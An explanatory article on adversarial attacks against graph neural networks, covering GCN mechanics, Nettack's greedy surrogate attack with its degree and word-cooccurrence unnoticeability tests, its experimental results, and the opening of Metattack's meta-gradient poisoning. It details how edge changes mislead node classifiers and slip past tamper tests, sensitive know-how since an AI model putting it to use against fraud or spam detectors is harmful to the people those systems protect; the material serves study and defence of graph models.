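# Adversarial attacks on graph neural networks through the structure of the graph, from Nettack onward

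## How graph neural networks classify nodes, and what an attacker can change

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges. It computes a representation of each node by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. GNNs suit problems in which the links between things carry information that the things alone lack. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, describes them as the default model for such data, with uses including recommendation, drug discovery, traffic forecasting and fraud detection.

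An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a model's data that makes the model give a wrong answer. On a graph, a *structure attack* adds or removes edges, while a *feature attack* changes the descriptions of the nodes. Either can make the model misclassify a node, sometimes without changing that node's own edges or description. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) mentions fraudsters who fake connections to customers with good credit, and spammers who create fake followers to spread fake news. Research on such attacks against GNNs grew rapidly from 2018, starting with Nettack, an algorithm that makes a model misclassify one chosen node. Metattack followed in 2019 and aimed to reduce a model's accuracy over a whole graph.

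### From a citation network to a prediction

In a citation network, for example, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A node's features record which words occur in the paper, and its class is the paper's topic. Two matrices hold all of this except the topics. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for every paper, with a 1 where two papers are linked and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has a row for every paper and a column for every word. Most of this research ignores the direction of citations, so A is symmetric and each edge appears in it twice.

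In node classification, a few of the papers are labelled with their topics, and the model has to predict the topics of the rest. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained with 20 labelled papers per class, or 5.2% of the nodes in the citation network Cora and 0.3% in the larger PubMed.

Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), became the standard GNN and the usual victim in the attack literature. With two layers it is

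Z = softmax( Â · ReLU( Â X W₁ ) · W₂ ),  where  Â = D^(−1/2) (A + I) D^(−1/2).

The matrix Â represents the graph's edges. Adding the identity matrix I to A gives every node an edge to itself, so that its own features are included when they are combined with its neighbors'. D is a diagonal matrix whose entry d_u is the number of edges at node u, counting the one to itself. Multiplying by D^(−1/2) on both sides gives the edge between nodes u and v the weight 1/√(d_u · d_v), which keeps a paper with hundreds of links from dominating the features of the papers near it.

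The rest of the formula reads from the inside out. Multiplying X by the weight matrix W₁ compresses each paper's word list, which has 1,433 entries in Cora, into 16 numbers. Multiplying by Â then replaces each paper's 16 numbers with a weighted sum, roughly an average, over the paper and its neighbours. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrix W₂ turns the 16 numbers into one score per topic, the second Â combines each paper's scores with its neighbours' scores, and softmax converts the results into probabilities. Training adjusts W₁ and W₂ so that the labelled papers get a high probability for their true topic. Each layer adds information from one link further away, so a two-layer GCN's prediction for a node depends on everything within two links of it.

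Other GNNs vary this recipe. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, put at least eight earlier models into one scheme, *message passing*. In every round a node v adds up a message from each neighbour w,

m_v = Σ_w M(h_v, h_w),

and then updates its own state to U(h_v, m_v), where h stands for a node's current representation and M and U are functions that the designer chooses and training tunes. (The full scheme also lets M depend on features of the edge.) In a GCN the message is the neighbour's representation times the edge weight above, and the update is a multiplication by W followed by ReLU. The sum has one term per edge. Whoever inserts an edge inserts a term, and whoever deletes one removes a term.

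A fake edge has more influence on a paper with few links. Suppose a paper has a single link, to another paper that also has only that link. Both have d = 2, counting self-loops, and the paper's new representation gives weight 1/2 to itself and 1/2 to its neighbour. An attacker then links it to an unrelated paper that had one link. The weights become 0.33 for the paper itself, 0.41 for the old neighbour and 0.33 for the unrelated paper, so almost a third of the total comes from the fake edge. If the paper had started with 99 such neighbours, the same edge would supply less than 1%.

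### What the edges are worth

Looking at a node's neighbours helps classify it in a citation network because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. This tendency is called *homophily*; the opposite, where edges mostly join nodes of different classes, is *heterophily*. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measures homophily with the edge homophily ratio h, the share of edges that connect two nodes of the same class. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) states the common convention that a graph is highly homophilous when h is about 0.5 or higher.

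Real graphs vary widely on this scale. *Understanding Heterophily for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports a related ratio of 0.83 for Cora, 0.25 for Chameleon (a network of Wikipedia pages) and 0.16 for Actor (a co-occurrence network). The ratio depends on the labels as much as on the graph. Papers cite work from their own field far more reliably than work from their own year, and the same study lists 0.26 for Arxiv-year, a citation network whose classes are periods of publication instead of subjects.

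Kipf and Welling also measured how much the edges contribute by running their network without Â, so that it used only each paper's words. Accuracy fell from 81.5% to 55.1% on Cora, from 70.3% to 46.5% on Citeseer, and from 79.0% to 71.4% on PubMed. These drops give a first idea of how much damage an attacker could do by changing edges, but the damage could be greater, because a wrong edge can be worse than none.

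The same few graphs recur throughout the attack literature. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), which introduced Nettack, used Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, a network of links between political blogs around the 2004 US election. It kept only the largest connected component of each graph, so its Citeseer has 2,110 nodes, while Kipf and Welling's has 3,327. Cora-ML is also a different version from the 2,708-node Cora, so accuracies on the two should not be compared directly. The large graph in later work is ogbn-arxiv, which Hu, Fey and colleagues (2020), in *Open Graph Benchmark*, built from computer science preprints in 40 subject areas.

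| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Average links per node | Counts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolBlogs | 1,222 | 16,714 | 27.4 | Zügner and colleagues |
| Citeseer | 2,110 | 3,757 | 3.6 | Zügner and colleagues |
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 7,981 | 5.7 | Zügner and colleagues |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 4.5 | Kipf and Welling |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 13.7 | Hu and colleagues |

The small citation graphs are a poor basis for general conclusions. Hu and colleagues cite an audit which found that 42% of the nodes in Cora and 62% in Citeseer leak information between their features and labels, and that 5% of Citeseer's nodes are duplicates. Experimenters also usually split these graphs into training and test nodes at random. The larger ogbn-arxiv graph is split by time, with models trained on papers up to 2017 and tested on papers from 2019 onwards. A GCN reaches 71.7% accuracy there, against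 55.5% for a network that ignores the citations, so edges matter on the larger graph too.

### Training with the test nodes present

Node classification in a single graph is usually *transductive*, which means that the test nodes are available during training. The graph includes the unlabelled papers from the start, with their words and links, and only their topics are missing. Because Â covers the whole graph, the features of these papers contribute to the representations of labelled papers during training. In *inductive* learning, the model must handle nodes that were absent during training, as is usual for test examples in machine learning.

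This distinction determines which kind of attack makes sense. An *evasion attack* changes the graph after training and leaves the model's weights alone. A *poisoning attack* changes the graph before training, so the model learns its weights from corrupted data. In the transductive setting, adding a fake link to an unlabelled paper alters the training data. Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion, the usual assumption in earlier work on other data, is unrealistic in this setting, and that an attack must still work after the model is retrained on the changed graph.

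The premise of that argument does not hold for many deployed systems. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, designed GraphSAGE for services such as Reddit, where new posts arrive constantly and the model cannot be retrained for each one. GraphSAGE learns a function that combines a node's features with those of a sample of its neighbours, and applies that function to nodes that were absent from training. An attacker can wait to attack such a system until it has been trained. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data*, observe that few attack papers study this inductive setting, although it is common in practice. The literature's emphasis on poisoning is therefore partly a result of its benchmarks.

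### The terms of an attack

One formula covers both timings. Write G for the clean graph and Ĝ for the attacked one. In the version that Jin and colleagues give, the attacker looks for

the Ĝ that minimises L_atk( f_θ*(Ĝ) ),  where θ* minimises L_train( f_θ(G′) ).

Here f_θ is the model with weights θ, L_train is the training loss, and L_atk is a loss that falls as the model's predictions get worse. If G′ is the clean graph, the attack does not change the weights, and the formula describes evasion. If G′ is the attacked graph, the formula describes poisoning, which is harder for the attacker because every candidate change to the edges also changes the weights that training produces.

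Attacks also differ in their goals. A *local* attack aims to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a *global* attack aims to reduce accuracy over all test nodes, with a single budget for the whole graph. Many papers call these "targeted" and "untargeted" attacks. Local attacks also differ in which nodes the attacker controls. In a *direct* attack, the changes involve the target itself, as when a user adds friends to their own account. In an *influencer* attack, they involve only other nodes. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who manipulates hijacked accounts to change the prediction for another account outside the fraudster's control. This is possible with a two-layer GCN because it classifies each node using information from nodes up to two links away.

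Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In Jin and colleagues' scheme, a *white-box* attacker has the model's weights, the graph and the training labels. A *gray-box* attacker has the labels but not the weights, and can use the labels to train a stand-in, the *surrogate model*, and attack that in the hope that the damage carries over to the real model. A *black-box* attacker has neither weights nor labels and learns about the model by querying it. Gray-box attackers can usually see the entire graph. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019), the Metattack paper, describes its attacker as having limited knowledge because it knows nothing about the victim model, but that attacker sees every edge, feature and training label.

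A *budget* Δ limits the changes. In its basic form it counts flipped entries,

Σ |X − X′| + Σ |A − A′| ≤ Δ,

where the second sum takes each pair of nodes once, so that adding or removing one edge costs 1. For a pure structure attack the first sum is zero.

Researchers score a local attack by the node's *classification margin*, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. A node with probability 0.7 for its true topic and 0.2 for the runner-up has a margin of 0.5. If the margin is negative, the model has misclassified the node. The margin is more informative than a count of errors because it shows how close an unsuccessful attack came.

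### Why methods for images do not carry over

Attacks on image classifiers typically compute the gradient of the model's loss with respect to each pixel, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss. An edge in a graph can only be added or removed, and a gradient, which describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, may poorly predict the effect of a whole edge. Trying every combination of changes is also infeasible. Cora-ML has nearly four million pairs of nodes, so an attacker allowed five edge changes can choose among roughly 8 × 10³⁰ sets of changes.

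Once trained, an image classifier also handles each image independently, so an attacker has to alter a photograph to make a fixed classifier misclassify it. In a graph, one change can affect many predictions, and an attacker can change the prediction for a node by altering its neighbours.

The last difficulty is deciding which changes count as small. People can agree that two images show the same thing, and a cap on the change per pixel captures that fairly well, but nobody can inspect a graph of several thousand nodes by eye. Sun and colleagues list possible measures, such as the number of common neighbours or the Jaccard similarity (the overlap between two sets as a share of their union), and note that few studies have examined them in depth for attacks. The budget is a convenient substitute, but five new links are a much bigger change for a paper with two links than for a blog with two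 hundred.

### Before 2018

Two earlier lines of work studied similar problems. One was on *collective classification*, an older family of methods that label linked items jointly. According to Zügner and colleagues, Torkamani and Lowd made one such method more robust in 2013 by training it against adversarial noise that changed the features but not the links.

The other came from network security, and there the attacker did change the graph. In *Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering*, Chen, Monrose and colleagues (2017) attacked Pleiades, a system that detects malware from failed look-ups in the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into IP addresses. Pleiades builds a graph of computers and the domains they look up, then clusters it to find groups of malicious domains. In one attack, infected machines that query a malicious domain also query a decoy, so the decoys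 have the same link pattern as the malicious domains and end up in the same clusters. Attackers who knew only about their own infected machines could make 84% of the clusters too noisy to use. Simple changes to the system's settings reduced that to 0.2%.

That work's assumptions are nearly the reverse of those GNN research later adopted. Chen and colleagues gave every attacker full knowledge of the algorithm and its settings, reasoning that vendors and researchers often publish them, and varied how much of the graph the attacker could see. These assumptions seem more natural for a real network. But the attacks were designed by hand for clustering, and Zügner and Günnemann objected that they did not generate changes in a principled way, by optimising an attacker's objective.

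In 2018 it was still unclear whether using a node's neighbours made a neural network's predictions more robust or more fragile. A prediction that draws on many nodes might change little when the data about one of them is false, as with the target with 99 links in the calculation above. But the same flow of information might also spread the damage, so that altering one node spoils the predictions for many others. Zügner and colleagues thought that nobody could foresee the answer without testing it.

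## Nettack: misleading the model about one node

Zügner and colleagues showed with Nettack that a GCN's prediction for a single node is fragile. On the citation network Cora-ML, the GCN classified 90% of the chosen target papers correctly before the attack and 1% after it. The attacker had no access to the GCN and changed only the target's own links and words. The work won the best research paper award at KDD 2018, a data-mining conference.

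### The attacker's problem

The attacker picks a target node t and wants the model to assign it a class other than its current one, c_old. The attacker controls a set of *attacker nodes*. They can change features only at these nodes, and can change an edge only if at least one of its ends is in the set. The set contains only t in a direct attack and excludes t in an influencer attack.

Within those limits and the budget Δ, the attacker looks for the changed graph (A′, X′) that maximises

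max over c ≠ c_old of ( ln Z*_t,c − ln Z*_t,c_old ),

where Z* = f_θ*(A′, X′) and θ* minimises L_train(θ; A′, X′).

Here Z*_t,c is the probability the model gives to class c for node t. The difference is positive when any wrong class is more probable than c_old, so the attacker does not have to choose a particular wrong class in advance.

This is a *bilevel* poisoning problem, meaning that one optimisation sits inside another. Exact scores would require training a separate GCN for every candidate graph, so Zügner and colleagues instead attacked a simpler model that they trained only once, and chose the changes one at a time.

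### A stand-in without ReLU

The simpler model, the surrogate, is a two-layer GCN with the ReLU step taken out. What remains is a chain of matrix products, and the two weight matrices merge into one:

Â ( Â X W₁ ) W₂ = Â² X W, with W = W₁W₂.

The softmax can go as well. It divides the exponentials of a node's scores by their common total, and that total cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another. The attacker's objective becomes the *surrogate loss*

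L_s = max over c ≠ c_old of [Â²XW]_t,c − [Â²XW]_t,c_old,

which is the surrogate's classification margin with the sign reversed. (This margin is a difference of raw scores, so it can exceed 1.)

The surrogate computes Â²XW, which gives each paper a weighted sum of topic scores. XW contains every paper's score on each topic, based on that paper's own words. Row t of Â² contains the weight of each paper's scores in the sum for paper t, which is zero for any paper more than two links from t. A structure attack changes the weights, and a feature attack changes the scores.

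The attacker trains W on the clean graph and then keeps it fixed, as Zügner and colleagues explain in a 2019 summary of the work. Strictly speaking, then, Nettack computes an evasion attack on the surrogate. It becomes a poisoning attack only in the evaluation, when the experimenters train a real GCN from scratch on the changed graph. The method doesn't guarantee that the attack will still work on a different model with newly learned weights, so the experimenters had to test this.

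### Choosing changes one at a time

Nettack starts from the clean graph and changes one edge or feature entry at a time until it has used up the budget. At each step, it lists every edge that the attacker may add or remove in the current graph and every feature entry that the attacker may flip. It computes the surrogate loss that would result from each change, then makes the change with the highest loss.

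Words are the easy part. While the rival class c stays fixed, the surrogate is linear in X, so each entry contributes independently. Adding word i to paper u changes the loss by exactly

[Â²]_t,u · ( W_i,c − W_i,c_old ),

and removing the word changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. A word has a large effect if it speaks strongly for the rival topic and if the paper carries much weight in t's vote. Edges are harder, because a new edge changes the weights of many papers at once.

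Greedy search requires far fewer evaluations than trying every combination of changes. In a direct attack on Cora-ML, 2,809 pairs of nodes include the target. Choosing five changes greedily takes about 14,000 evaluations, while there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of five. However, greedy search may miss two changes that have little effect separately but a large effect together.

### A worked example

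A graph with five nodes and two classes is enough to follow the loop by hand. The target t is linked to a and b, and the only other link is between c and d. Let C be the vector that holds, for each node, the score for t's true class minus the score for the other class, computed from that node's own features. Its entries are +1 for t, a and b, and −1 for c and d. The surrogate margin of t is then [Â²C]_t.

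Before the attack, row t of Â² gives weight 0.44 to t and 0.34 each to a and b. All three weights count toward the true class, for a margin of 1.12. This is a direct attack on edges only, so the attacker may change any edge attached to t.

| Change | Neighbours of t afterwards | Surrogate margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | a, b | 1.12 |
| Add t–c | a, b, c | 0.64 |
| Add t–d | a, b, c, d | 0.37 |
| Remove t–a | b, c, d | 0.09 |
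| Remove t–b | c, d | −0.33 |

Adding t–c lowers the weight of t to 0.40 and the weights of a and b to 0.27 each. Node c gets 0.17, and d gets 0.12 because it is now two links from the target, even though its own links did not change. The margin falls to 0.40 + 0.27 + 0.27 − 0.17 − 0.12, which is 0.64 when computed from the unrounded weights. Removing t–a instead would lower it only to 1.00, so the greedy rule selects the new edge.

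At the next step, adding t–d gives a margin of 0.369 and removing t–a gives 0.371, so Nettack adds t–d. After that, only deletions lower the margin. By the end, t, c and d form a triangle in which each node has a weight of one third, and the margin is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3.

The attack used four changes, which is the target's degree plus two, the budget Zügner and colleagues allowed in their experiments. This was enough to replace all of the target's neighbours. The example leaves out the degree test described below, which means little on a graph of five nodes. It also lets the attacker delete the only link that a and b each have. By default, GreatX, a software library that implements Nettack, does not allow the attack to delete a node's only link.

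### Why plain gradients mislead on 0/1 entries

To avoid scoring every edge separately, an attacker could adapt the standard shortcut from image attacks and treat each entry of A as a number between 0 and 1, compute the slope of the loss with respect to all entries in one pass, and flip the entry with the most promising slope.

In the five-node graph, slopes give poor estimates of the effect of adding or deleting a whole edge. At the start, the slope of the margin for the missing edge t–c is −0.93, which gives an estimated drop of 0.93 if the edge is added. The actual drop is 0.48, so the estimate is too high by a factor of two. For deleting the existing edge t–a, the estimated drop is about 0.01 and the actual drop is 0.12, so the estimate is too low by a factor of nine.

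The normalisation in Â causes most of the trouble. A new edge of very small weight between t and c would be scaled by about 1/√(3 · 2), or 0.41, because it hardly changes their degrees. An edge of weight 1 raises both degrees by one, so it is scaled by 1/√(4 · 3), or 0.29, and it also shrinks the weights of t's other links.

Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against true changes in loss and found the same problem in real data. For some edges the gradient even had the wrong sign, so an attacker following it would have strengthened the correct prediction. Their method avoids extrapolation by computing exactly how changing a whole edge affects the surrogate, though the effect on the real GCN remains an estimate.

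### Updating Â² without recomputing it

Exact scores are affordable only if each one is cheap. Recomputing Â² for every candidate edge would be far too slow, but most of its entries do not change. For two different nodes u and v,

[Â²]_uv = ( a_uv/d_u + a_uv/d_v + Σ_k a_uk a_kv / d_k ) / √(d_u d_v),

where a_uv is an entry of A and d includes the self-loop, as before. The sum runs over the common neighbours of u and v. (The diagonal entries follow a similar formula.)

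Flipping the edge between nodes m and n changes two entries of A, a_mn and a_nm, and the degrees d_m and d_n. Only the terms of the sum with k = m and k = n can change. The attacker can therefore compute an entry's new value from the old one by subtracting the few outdated terms and adding their replacements, which takes the same amount of work however large the graph is.

In the example, the entry for t and d is zero before the attacker adds the edge t–c. Afterwards, the two nodes have one common neighbour, c, and d_c = 3, d_t = 4 and d_d = 2. The new entry is (1/3)/√(4 · 2) = 0.12, the weight given above.

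Only row t matters to the attacker, and only its entries within two links of the target. Write h for the number of nodes in that region, N for the number of nodes in the graph, D for the number of features and |𝒜| for the number of attacker nodes. The running time is then of the order of

Δ · |𝒜| · ( N · h + D ).

For each of the Δ changes, the algorithm evaluates up to N possible partners for every attacker node, taking time of about h for each, and up to D features, taking constant time for each. Zügner and colleagues measured running time and found that it grew linearly with the number of changes and the number of influencers. The algorithm is fast on graphs with a few thousand nodes, but its running time also grows with N, and each run attacks only one target.

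### Keeping the degree distribution

A budget limits how much an attacker can change but not how odd the resulting graph looks. Zügner and colleagues therefore added two tests of whether a change is "unnoticeable", and Nettack discards any candidate change that fails either test.

One test concerns the degrees. In many real networks the share of nodes with k links falls roughly as a power law, k^(−α), so that most nodes have few links and a handful have very many. The test checks whether the clean and the changed graph could plausibly share a single exponent α. It takes the n nodes with at least k_min links, with degrees k_i that leave out self-loops, and estimates

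α ≈ 1 + n / Σ log( k_i / (k_min − ½) ).

Clauset, Shalizi and Newman derived this approximation for large k_min in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007). GreatX sets k_min to 2, so its estimate is rough.

The next step is the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the fitted curve matches the degrees:

l = n log α + n α log k_min − (α + 1) Σ log k_i.

The test computes l for the clean graph, for the changed graph and for the two lists of degrees pooled together. The statistic

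Λ = 2 · ( l_clean + l_changed ) − 2 · l_pooled

is close to zero when one shared exponent fits as well as two separate ones. The procedure comes from Bessi (2015), in *Two samples test for discrete power-law distributions*, who wanted an alternative to the common Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. That test assumes continuous data, and whole-number data such as degrees contain many ties, which make its p-values approximate. For large samples from the same power law, Bessi's statistic follows a χ² distribution with one degree of freedom.

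The 2018 conference paper printed a plus sign before the last term of l. Zügner and colleagues corrected it to a minus on their project page, and the formula above uses the minus. Bessi's paper has the same error, although the likelihood printed just above it implies a minus. The documented code of DeepRobust, another library of graph attacks and defences, still has the plus.

Nettack accepts a change only if Λ stays below about 0.004. A statistician would normally reject a shared exponent only when Λ exceeded 3.84, which happens by chance in one case out of twenty. Zügner and colleagues reasoned that someone looking for tampering would worry more about missing it than about false alarms, so they set the threshold low enough that two graphs with degrees drawn independently from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

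That makes the test appear stricter than it is, because the attacked graph is not an independent sample. It starts as an exact copy of the clean graph, with Λ = 0, and moves away from it edge by edge. In a graph with 2,000 nodes of degree two or more, whose log degrees average 1.4, one new edge between two nodes with three links each gives Λ ≈ 0.0001. Five such edges between separate pairs give 0.003, which passes, and ten give 0.011, which fails. With the uncorrected sign, the five edges would score 0.006 and fail too, so experiments run with different libraries may have imposed different limits. Λ grows roughly with the square of the number of such edges and shrinks in proportion to the size of the graph, so an attack on one poorly connected paper in a large network will barely change it.

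Checking the test takes as little computation as updating Â², because α and l depend on the degrees only through n and the sum of the degrees' logarithms, and one edge changes at most two terms of that sum.

### Keeping words in plausible company

The other test applies to features. Counting how often each word occurs would not be enough, because an attacker could put together two words that never appear in the same paper without disturbing the counts. Zügner and colleagues instead built a graph of words, with an edge between two words if at least one paper in the clean data contains both. Removing a word is always allowed. Adding word i to paper u is allowed if

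(1/|S_u|) · Σ_j E_ij / d_j > σ,

where the sum runs over the set S_u of words already in the paper, E_ij is 1 if words i and j occur together somewhere, and d_j is the number of words that occur with j. The left side is the probability of reaching i by starting at a random word of the paper and taking one random step in the word graph. The threshold σ is half the largest value that this probability could have for the paper.

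For example, a paper might contain just two words, a technical term that occurs with four other words and a common word that occurs with a hundred. The largest possible probability is (1/4 + 1/100)/2 = 0.13, so the threshold is 0.065. A new word that has occurred with the technical term has a probability of at least 0.125 and passes, while one that has occurred only with the common word has a probability of 0.005 and fails. The test is intended to give very little weight to sharing a common word with the paper.

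The effect shows in the words that Nettack changed most often. In papers on neural networks, the constrained attack most often changed "probabilistic", "probability" and "bayesian", which already occurred 25, 38 and 28 times in that class. Without the constraint, the most frequently changed words included "david", which had never occurred there, and "efforts", which had occurred twice. Zügner and colleagues also ran the attack without either constraint. The attack still succeeded with both constraints in place, but without the degree test, the degree distribution drifted further from the original with every change.

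The degree test applies to the graph as a whole, so a paper with one citation can end up with four. It doesn't cover which papers the new edges join. Neither test shows that the target's true class is still correct after the attack, a question that later work took up. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) lists later tests of clustering coefficients, which measure how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other, and of the homophily of individual nodes.

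### How the 2018 experiments worked

Zügner and colleagues attacked nodes in Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They kept the labels of 20% of the nodes and hid the rest. They used half of the labelled nodes to train the surrogate and the other half to decide when to stop training. They ran the experiments on five random splits.

The Nettack experiments used 40 targets per split, chosen from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly. Ten had the highest margins, ten had the lowest, and 20 were random. Half the targets came from the extremes, so the average results do not describe a typical node. The selection has nevertheless remained in use, and DeepRobust's *Introduction to Graph Attack with Examples* points users to a script that reproduces it.

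The budget for each target was its degree plus two, because well-connected nodes had proved harder to attack. For influencer attacks, the experimenters picked five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood. After each attack they trained the victim model on the changed graph ten times and recorded how often it still classified the target correctly. Most of the figures below are based on 2,000 trained models (40 targets × five splits × ten trainings).

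The Nettack experiments covered three models: the GCN, the Column Network and DeepWalk. The Column Network, like the GCN, is a neural network that combines information from neighbouring nodes. DeepWalk instead learns a vector for each node from random walks along the edges, without using features or labels, and a separate logistic regression then predicts the classes from these vectors. The attacks on DeepWalk changed only edges, as did those on the PolBlogs dataset, whose nodes have no features.

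Two simpler direct attacks served as baselines. The random attack adds edges from the target to random nodes of other classes. The gradient attack, adapted from the fast gradient sign method for images, adds or removes edges according to the gradient of the loss.

### What the attacks achieved

When the attacker could alter both edges and words, an average of about three changes was enough to make the surrogate itself misclassify a target node in Cora-ML. Changing edges did more damage than changing words, and changing both did the most.

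The damage carried over to the retrained models. The table gives the share of targets that each model classified correctly, using the figures from the conference poster by Zügner and colleagues. (The paper's own table swaps the clean values for the Column Network and DeepWalk.)

| Graph and model | Clean | Nettack, direct | Gradient | Random | Nettack, influencer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
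| Cora-ML, Column Network | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Cora-ML, DeepWalk | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Citeseer, Column Network | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| PolBlogs, GCN | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| PolBlogs, Column Network | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
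| PolBlogs, DeepWalk | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

The clean figures are below 1, even though the surrogate had classified every target correctly, because the victims are different models and some targets were already borderline.

The result for DeepWalk is the most surprising. Nettack's surrogate is a simplified GCN, whereas DeepWalk has no layers, uses no word features and learns from the graph without labels. Yet DeepWalk's accuracy on Cora-ML fell from 0.84 to 0.02. The attack evidently does not depend on the particular weights of the GCN. It links the target to nodes of another class, which will harm any method that relies on the target's links. The Column Network held up better, especially on PolBlogs, but its accuracy there before the attack is uncertain, because the 2019 summary by Zügner and colleagues gives 0.82 instead of 0.63.

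On Cora-ML, the GCN still classified 3% of the targets correctly after the gradient attack and 1% after Nettack, a smaller gap than the argument about 0/1 entries would lead one to expect. An attacker allowed this many changes can cause a misclassification even with a poor estimate of each change's effect. The gap was wider on PolBlogs, where the GCN still classified 41% of the targets correctly after the gradient attack, which did worse than adding edges at random.

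The results for random edges also show how generous the budget was. With a budget of the target's degree plus two changes, a direct attacker can always give the target more false neighbours than it has real ones, or cut every real link and add two false ones, as in the five-node example. Even random edges to nodes of other classes cut the GCN's score on Cora-ML from 0.90 to 0.61. The damage was greater on PolBlogs, probably because it has only two classes, so all the false neighbours push the prediction towards the same wrong one. Nettack's near-zero scores therefore apply to a target whose surroundings an attacker may replace, and they do not establish that one or two edges suffice. Later tests have used tighter limits. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), which still includes Nettack, gives attackers budgets of one to five.

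Nettack keeps the surrogate's weights fixed during the attack, which left open whether its changes would still mislead a model retrained on the changed graph. Zügner and colleagues tested both a GCN with its original weights and a GCN trained afresh on the changed graph. Direct attacks misled both about almost every target, which justified keeping the surrogate's weights fixed.

The GCN's accuracy also varied with the degree of the target:

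| Links of the target | 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–20 | 21–100 | Over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.878 | 0.823 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After Nettack | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.05 |

Well-connected nodes were slightly harder to mislead. The differences would surely have been much larger with a fixed budget, since here the attack could make 102 changes for a node with a hundred links but only three for a node with one link.

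### Attackers with less reach or less information

Influencer attacks were much weaker. On Cora-ML they reduced the GCN's share of correct targets to 0.67, and on PolBlogs only from 0.93 to 0.86. A blog in PolBlogs has 27 links on average, so an attacker who controls five nodes near the target leaves most of its surroundings untouched. The experiment may understate what influencers can do, because the five nodes were chosen at random. GreatX instead selects the neighbours whose removal would lower the target's margin most, and it excludes edges between an influencer and the target, although the 2018 paper's definition permits them.

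Influencer attacks are nevertheless more worrying for many real systems, because the target's owner sees no suspicious change on their own account. Zügner and colleagues list link farms and hijacked accounts as means of influencer attack, and buying likes or followers as an example of a direct attack.

All these attackers could see the entire graph. Zügner and colleagues tested how much that mattered by giving Nettack only part of Cora-ML, starting with the target's neighbours and expanding outwards to a chosen size. They trained the surrogate on that part alone, copied the resulting changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on it. Direct attacks still did serious damage when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, though they needed more changes than with full knowledge. Influencer attacks needed 75% of the graph and a larger number of changes. The 10% used in the direct attacks contained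 the target's immediate surroundings, whereas a random 10% would have left out most of the links that determine the prediction.

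## Metattack: poisoning the whole graph with meta-gradients

Nettack attacks one node per run, so it is poorly suited to lowering a model's accuracy across a whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack in 2019 to do this with a single budget of edge changes. On Cora-ML, changing 5% of the edges (about 400 of 7,981) raised a GCN's error rate on the unlabelled papers from 16.6% to 24.5%.

Metattack accounts for how each edge affects the surrogate's learned weights, which Nettack keeps fixed. Most of Metattack's damage came from this effect on the weights.

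### The graph as a hyperparameter

Metattack addresses the bilevel poisoning problem directly by searching for the changed graph that minimises the attacker's loss, L_atk, after a model has trained on that graph. The attack may change at most Δ edges, may not isolate any node, and does not change the features. The changed graph must also pass Nettack's test on the degree distribution.

A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the learning rate, that a designer fixes before training. Researchers in *meta-learning*, the study of how to improve learning procedures, sometimes tune hyperparameters using a *meta-gradient*, which measures how the loss at the end of training would change if the setting changed slightly. Metattack computes meta-gradients for the adjacency matrix and uses them to look for the graph that makes training turn out worst. Muñoz-González and colleagues had tried this kind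 of poisoning in 2017 on data without links. Their attack worked on simple linear models but had little success against deep networks.

The attacker wants a high loss on the unlabelled nodes but does not know their classes. Zügner and Günnemann tried two substitutes for that loss. The first, *Meta-Train*, raises the loss on the labelled nodes, because a model that fits its training data badly will probably do badly on other nodes too. But an overfitted model can combine a low training loss with poor predictions on unlabelled nodes, and Meta-Train does not optimize for that kind of damage.

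*Meta-Self* uses self-training. The attacker trains a surrogate on the clean graph, treats its predictions for the unlabelled nodes as their true classes, and then tries to raise the loss on these nodes, L_self. The surrogate still learns only from the real labels, and the attacker uses the predicted ones only to measure the damage. Many predictions will be wrong (a GCN misclassifies about one paper in six on the clean Cora-ML), but the attacker gets an estimate of the damage that covers 90% of the graph instead of 10%.

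### Differentiating through training

Write L for the loss that the attacker wants to raise, either L_train or L_self, so that L_atk = −L. Suppose the surrogate trains by plain gradient descent with learning rate α:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α ∇_θ L_train(θ_t, A).

After T steps, L depends on the graph in two ways. The matrix A appears in the formula for the predictions, and it has also shaped the weights θ_T. The chain rule gives one term for each:

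∇_A^meta L = ∂L/∂A + ∂L/∂θ_T · dθ_T/dA.

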